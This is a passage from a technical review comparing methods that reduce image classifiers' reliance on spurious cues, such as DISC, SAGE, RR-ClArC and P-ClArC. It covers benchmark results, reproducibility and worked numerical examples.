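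- Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, make a classifier decide only from a list of visual attributes. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, labels the training images for each attribute.
- D2CP, by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, uses a diffusion model to find likely spurious concepts, then trains separate branches for the class and the spurious feature.

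The next table gives worst-group accuracy for these methods and four others that the same papers report. DFR retrains the last layer on a small set of images with balanced groups. DaC trains on recombined parts of images, DDB generates images that break the spurious correlation, and CPT keeps the network fixed and adjusts a small number of added inputs. The MetaShift column covers only the cat-and-dog task with shelves in the test images.

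| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | Training, on Waterbirds | 88.7% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-based classifier | Validation | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| CoBalT | None | 90.6% | – |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 79.1% |
| D2CP | None in training | 90.8% | – |
| DaC | Validation | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 72.8% |
| DDB | Yes | 93.0% | – |
| CPT | Training | 93.5% | – |

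DISC now trails the best of these methods by 4.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on MetaShift. It is still slightly ahead of DFR on MetaShift, although DFR is one of the strongest methods on Waterbirds. Zhao and colleagues also report 82.2% for D2CP on a dataset they call MetaShift, but that is a different task, with indoor and outdoor backgrounds. They use a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the ResNet-50 that DISC used on both datasets, and do not include DISC in their comparison.

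Later papers disagree about whether DISC uses group labels. Luo and colleagues list it among methods that use none, while Arefin and colleagues list it among those that use them in both training and validation. Each classification fits some of the experiments, since Wu and colleagues used group labels to train on Waterbirds but not on MetaShift. This matters when comparing DISC with SAGE, which scored 0.8 points higher on Waterbirds without the labels that DISC had.

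To use DISC, someone has to name the concepts and choose suitable categories for each dataset, but Stable Diffusion generates the example images, and nobody has to label the training photographs for beds or bamboo. Arefin and colleagues also object that DISC needs extra annotations of possible spurious features, which overstates the work involved.

Small differences between papers mean little because even ordinary training gives different results in each. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 62.6% in Arefin and colleagues' comparison, 63.7% in Wu and colleagues' and 73.2% in Luo and colleagues'. The MetaShift data differ too: Luo and colleagues used 1,024 training images, 99 fewer than Wu and colleagues list. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports that three landbird species in Waterbirds are mislabeled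 as waterbirds, which distorts worst-group accuracy. When the leading methods are a point or two apart, such label errors could change their order.

Luo and colleagues' experiments support the idea that the choice of synthetic images matters. They doubled the training set with images generated from the prompt "a photo of" and the class name, and compared this with adding the same number of images aimed at rare clusters. On MetaShift, the generic images raised worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 65.6%, and the targeted ones raised it to 70.3%. On Waterbirds, the generic images lowered it from 73.2% to 70.5%, while the targeted ones raised it to 77.5%. These figures come from a single random seed and leave out the final retraining step. The MetaShift results resemble DISC's, where random concept images helped little and ranked ones helped a lot. But SAGE chooses what to generate by how rare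 each cluster is, so good targeting does not require measuring variance across environments.

Kim, Wang and Qiu found the MetaShift cues with an even simpler method. They used LLaVA to describe each training image, extracted keywords from the descriptions, and correlated each keyword with the class. The 16 words above their threshold included all four known cues (bed, couch, bench and bike). DISC's top three concepts for cats included "bed" but not "sofa", though a longer list is more likely to include any given cue. Correlation alone doesn't distinguish spurious cues from causal ones, so a word like "whiskers" would also pass the threshold if it appeared in the descriptions often enough. The search for cues probably contributed little to their 78.0% accuracy, because it removed only three of the attributes on their original list.

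### Has anyone reproduced DISC's results?

No one seems to have independently reproduced DISC. Kim, Wang and Qiu mark its MetaShift result as taken from the original paper. Arefin and colleagues report the same Waterbirds figures as Wu and colleagues, including the spread. Luo and colleagues took their MetaShift figures from the paper that introduced DaC, and their DISC result also matches the original exactly. The later tables that repeat 88.7% and 73.5% are therefore not further evidence for those figures. Wu and colleagues have released their code, concept bank and training commands, so a rerun should be feasible.

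Delzer and Bender reimplemented five correction methods in 2026, including GroupDRO and DFR but not DISC. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved performance most consistently. Like DISC, it changes the training data. It adds edited copies of images, each with a small change that would reverse the classifier's decision. This result is encouraging for changing the training data in general, but it does not test how DISC chooses the changes.

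Delzer and Bender also made their tests harder than usual by keeping the spurious correlation in the validation set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings and which version to keep. The set had so few minority examples that those choices became unreliable. Wu and colleagues' MetaShift validation set is much more helpful because its 34 cats and 47 dogs all appear with shelves, as in the test. If they used it to choose the final model, DISC and its baselines all benefited from being selected under the test conditions. Someone who had only images of cats on beds and dogs on benches could not select a model this way, and DISC's accuracy in that situation is unknown.

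## Reducing a model's sensitivity directly

DISC tries to weaken a classifier's reliance on a concept by blending images into the training data. One can also change the network itself by computing the CAV of a concept that someone has already judged spurious and making the classifier insensitive to that direction. This tests whether directional sensitivity is related to the classifier's behaviour. If a classifier still mistakes dogs on beds for cats after its directional sensitivity to beds has fallen to zero, directional sensitivity was a poor measure of its reliance on beds.

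These methods lower TCAV's directional sensitivity, not DISC's variance score. DISC's score can be positive even when directional sensitivity is zero, as in the untrained cat-and-bed classifier, so it would be a poor check on whether such a correction had worked.

### Penalising the gradient

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. It briefly retrains a finished classifier with an extra term in the loss:

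L = L_class + λ ( ∇_a [ m · f(a) ] · v )²

Here L_class is the classification loss, and v is the CAV. The symbol a stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and f(a) is the list of logits the rest of the network computes from them. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and m has one entry per class. If m is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, the expression in the large brackets is the directional sensitivity of "cat", and the penalty is its square.

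For the dog on the bed, the bed direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the directional sensitivities of "cat" and "dog" were 1.5 and 0.2. Suppose the penalty alone changes the head until both sensitivities are zero. Subtracting 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the cat weights (0.5, 1.5) gives (−0.4, 0.3), and subtracting 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the dog weights (1, −0.5) gives (0.88, −0.66). The photograph's embedding is still (2, 1), so the cat logit becomes −0.5 and the dog logit 1.1, and the probability of "dog" rises from 27% to 83%. In real training, the classification loss also changes the weights.

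To correct all classes together, Dreyer and colleagues set each entry of m to 1 or −1 at random for every image. If all the entries were 1, a sensitivity of 1.5 for "cat" and one of −1.5 for "dog" would cancel out and go unpenalized. They also freeze every layer up to the one where they computed the CAV, because training could otherwise change the direction that represents the concept.

If the CAV doesn't match the concept's true direction, penalizing sensitivity to it can make the classifier rely more on the concept. In an earlier example, the true bed direction was (1, 0), the classifier-based CAV was (0.71, −0.71) and the class weights were (1, 2). Removing the sensitivity to that CAV changes the weights to (1.5, 1.5). The penalty is then zero, but adding a bed now raises the logit by 1.5 instead of 1, so the classifier relies more on beds than before.

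Dreyer and colleagues measured this kind of error by adding a known cue to images and comparing the change in activations with the CAV. In a VGG-16 network, the pattern-CAVs of Pahde and colleagues had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while vectors from support vector machines and three kinds of regression were below 0.6. Pattern-CAVs also gave the best corrections. DISC computes its vectors with a support vector machine, so using them directly in RR-ClArC would be unwise.

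### Projecting the concept out

P-ClArC (the P is for "projective"), an older method by Anders and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and edits the activations of every image that passes through the network:

a′ = a − v ( v · (a − z) )

The CAV v has length 1, and z is the average of the activations of images without the concept. After this step, every image's activations have the same component in the concept's direction as z.

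As before, images without beds have an average embedding of (1, 1). The same photograph extends 2 units in the bed direction and this average extends 1.4, so P-ClArC subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and the photograph's embedding becomes (1.64, 0.52). The cat logit falls from 2.5 to 1.6 and the dog logit from 1.5 to 1.38. The probability of "cat" drops from 73% to 55%, so the classifier still gives the wrong answer. All images now extend 1.4 units in the bed direction, so the bed no longer distinguishes this photograph, but those 1.4 units still favour "cat". Retraining the layers after the projection can correct for that.

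### Whether reliance falls with sensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on four datasets and three networks. They added cues to three of the datasets by brightening hand X-rays of one age group, hiding a text message in the least significant bits of some melanoma images, and stamping a time on photographs of tench, a fish. In the fourth dataset, CelebA, the cue occurs naturally, because people with collars are rarely blond. RR-ClArC trains the model to have low sensitivity, so low sensitivity alone doesn't show that the method works. The independent evidence is accuracy on test images that have the cue. The table gives the results for EfficientNet-B0, with sensitivities from the appendix to *From Hope to Safety*.

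| Cue | Sensitivity left | Accuracy with cue, before | Accuracy with cue, after | Accuracy on clean test set, before | Accuracy on clean test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4% | 44.3% | 70.3% | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Hidden message | 2% | 62.9% | 75.6% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| Timestamp | 31% | 53.2% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Collar | 0% | 58.3% | 77.6% | 96.6% | 92.0% |

Accuracy with the cue present rose by 10 to 28 points in all twelve combinations of dataset and network. The uncorrected models also had ten extra epochs of training, so the penalty caused the gains. This is good evidence that directional sensitivity to a well-aligned vector is part of how these networks use a cue.

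The collar network still seems to rely on collars, even though it has no measurable sensitivity to them left. It still does 14 points worse on people with collars. Some of these people may be harder to classify for other reasons, but in heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction, the collar also accounts for 21% of the relevance, down only from 26%. A collar presumably changes the activations in more directions than one vector can capture.

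Models with equal sensitivities can also behave differently. An older method, RRR, penalises the gradient at pixels that somebody has marked as irrelevant. On the timestamp task, EfficientNet had almost exactly the same sensitivity after RRR as after RR-ClArC, and the same share of relevance on the timestamp, but its accuracy on stamped images was 59.1% with RRR and 70.8% with RR-ClArC.

As Dreyer and colleagues increased the penalty strength λ, accuracy on images with the cue rose to a peak and then fell, because a strong penalty on an imperfect vector also suppresses useful features.

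### An independent test with very little data

Delzer and Bender tested both methods under much harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the *symmetric* versions, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other class had the opposite value, so each of the two minority groups had eight training and two validation images. In the *asymmetric* versions, one class was split evenly and the other was 98% biased, which left a single minority group of that size.

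The tasks and cues were:

- Squares: whether a small drawn square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
- Smiling: whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue.
- Blond: whether a celebrity is blond, with gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17: whether a tissue slide shows cancer, with the colour cast of the hospital's equipment as the cue.
- Follicles: how mature an ovarian follicle is, with its size as the cue. This dataset kept its natural bias and all 1,507 images.

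They trained one ResNet-18 per dataset and applied every correction to that network. They gave the true group labels to the methods that need them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. CFKD stands for counterfactual knowledge distillation.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
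| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 91.5% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 79.6% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 86.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 87.2% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
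| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

The average gains over the nine rows are 4 points for DFR, 7 for GroupDRO, 11 for P-ClArC, 14 for RR-ClArC and 19 for CFKD. So acting on a concept direction helped more than rebalancing the groups, even with a vector that depended on eight minority images. P-ClArC improved every dataset, and RR-ClArC usually improved them more. On the asymmetric Squares, RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 12% to 81%. Neither helped much with gender, which has no single simple visual form.

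The comparison is not quite even. CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher to judge its edited images. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on unbiased data in place of a human expert, which gave CFKD knowledge that the other methods lacked. DFR had to reuse training images, in most cases just 32 of them, to retrain the last layer. The network usually classified those images perfectly already, so there was almost no error to learn from. GroupDRO had a similar problem because it started from an already trained network. The results cover only one network per dataset and include no spreads, so differences of a few points mean little.

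### When nobody supplies the labels

Someone has to identify which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which computes a relevance heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot. Even then, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On the Blond task, the plots often grouped people by background colour, and on Camelyon17, the method picked up a black bar in a few images instead of the colour cast.

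The next table shows average group accuracy with the true labels, then with SpRAy's.

| Dataset | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1% | 61.3 / 64.2% | 78.6 / 76.1% | 79.6 / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8% | 77.1 / 76.8% | 85.2 / 76.2% | 92.4 / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0% | 56.3 / 59.6% | 65.9 / 64.6% | 68.7 / 57.0% |
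| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5% | 81.0 / 77.0% | 81.5 / 76.5% | 75.1 / 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1% | 79.2 / 73.5% | 76.6 / 78.3% | 79.8 / 68.8% |

RR-ClArC had the largest losses, and on Follicles it scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On the Smiling task, only 20% of the images that SpRAy placed in one minority group belonged there.

The main reason, at least on the Smiling task, was the difficulty of choosing good settings rather than bad vectors. Delzer and Bender looked at the 20 RR-ClArC settings with the best validation scores and found one that would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. They could not have known to choose it, because the validation set had only two images per minority group and some of those were mislabelled. RR-ClArC is especially prone to this problem because its results vary widely with the layer, the type of vector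 and the value of λ, and with so many settings to compare, a bad one is more likely to look good. P-ClArC has fewer settings but had the same problem. On the asymmetric Blond task, projecting after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but projecting after the sixth would have scored best on the test set. Results were erratic even with near-perfect labels. On the symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did seven points better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

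CFKD's failure on the asymmetric Camelyon17 remains unexplained. The edited slides looked plausible, but without a pathologist, Delzer and Bender could not tell whether the edits were correct.

### Damage to features that share the direction

P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network represents is perpendicular to the CAV. If a classifier instead recognises cats along a shape direction whose cosine similarity with the bed direction is c, projecting out the bed direction leaves 1 − c² of the shape signal that reaches the logits. The classifier keeps 64% of that signal when c = 0.6 and only 19% when c = 0.9.

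Overlaps this large do occur. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the CAVs of ten background objects with the average directions of ten classes of computer-drawn birds, and the similarity reached 0.90 in one network. The paper's main example is a horse classifier that relies on hurdles. The hurdle direction overlaps with the direction for stripes, so removing it also removes information that distinguishes zebras from horses.

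They then measured the harm on clean images (those without the cue). The table shows the results for ResNet-18. The last column gives the results with their remedy, which applies the projection only if the network predicts a class associated with the cue and a separate detector finds the cue in the image.

| Task | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Conditional projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bird classes, green box | 98.8% | 40.1% | 97.6% |
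| Ten bird classes, ten objects | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% |
| Skin lesions, three artefacts | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |

In the green-box task, the network had learned to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. As a result, class 1 birds without the box also had large components along the box's vector, and the projection shifted them into class 0. P-ClArC's perfect score on birds with the box is therefore uninformative, because all of those birds belong to class 0 and its other scores match those of a classifier that labels every bird class 0. For skin lesions, the vector for light reflections was also activated by pale skin and white patches, and a dermatologist might well want the classifier to use these features.

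The conditional version mostly prevents harm to clean images and does not necessarily improve accuracy on images that contain the cue. In VGG-16, it restored clean accuracy to 98.8%, but accuracy on birds with the green box stayed at 27.3%, the same as before any correction, even though the share of heatmap relevance on the box had halved. When an image contains the cue, the projection still removes anything else that shares the cue's direction.

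RR-ClArC can also protect other classes, because m can restrict the penalty to one class. Dreyer and colleagues used this to make "tench" insensitive to timestamps without applying the penalty to "digital clock" and "scoreboard". In VGG-16, RR-ClArC preserved accuracy on those related classes, whereas P-ClArC lowered it. The restriction does not help if the cue overlaps with a causal feature of the same class, for example if the direction for beds also partly encodes cats.

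### What a ranking would have to supply

In all of these experiments, the researchers had planted the cues or identified them beforehand, rather than taking them from DISC's ranking. Using the ranking this way would require more than identifying the right concepts and ordering them correctly.

The ranking would have to give the class for which each concept is spurious, since stripes are a shortcut for horses but a proper feature of zebras. DISC names a dominant class but does not check whether other classes need the concept. The ranking would also have to show that the classifier currently uses the concept, which a variance of loss gradients cannot establish. Finally, each concept would need a vector that matches how the classifier's activations change when the concept is added to a photograph. Bareeva and colleagues found that pairs of images with and without the cue can greatly improve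 this match, but DISC's generated pictures are not paired. For the green box in ResNet-18, a pattern-CAV from such pairs had a similarity of 0.82 with the true change, against 0.56 for one from ordinary training images and 0.10 for a support vector machine trained on the pairs.

The most important addition would be the overlap between each suspect vector and the features that the class depends on. Measuring it requires someone to specify those features, which is the knowledge that DISC's clustering was supposed to replace. Without that knowledge, an error near the top of the list does far more harm in P-ClArC than in DISC. If "paw" outranks "bed", DISC blends some pictures of paws into photographs of dogs and may choose a different concept in the next epoch, while P-ClArC removes the paw concept from every image the classifier processes.
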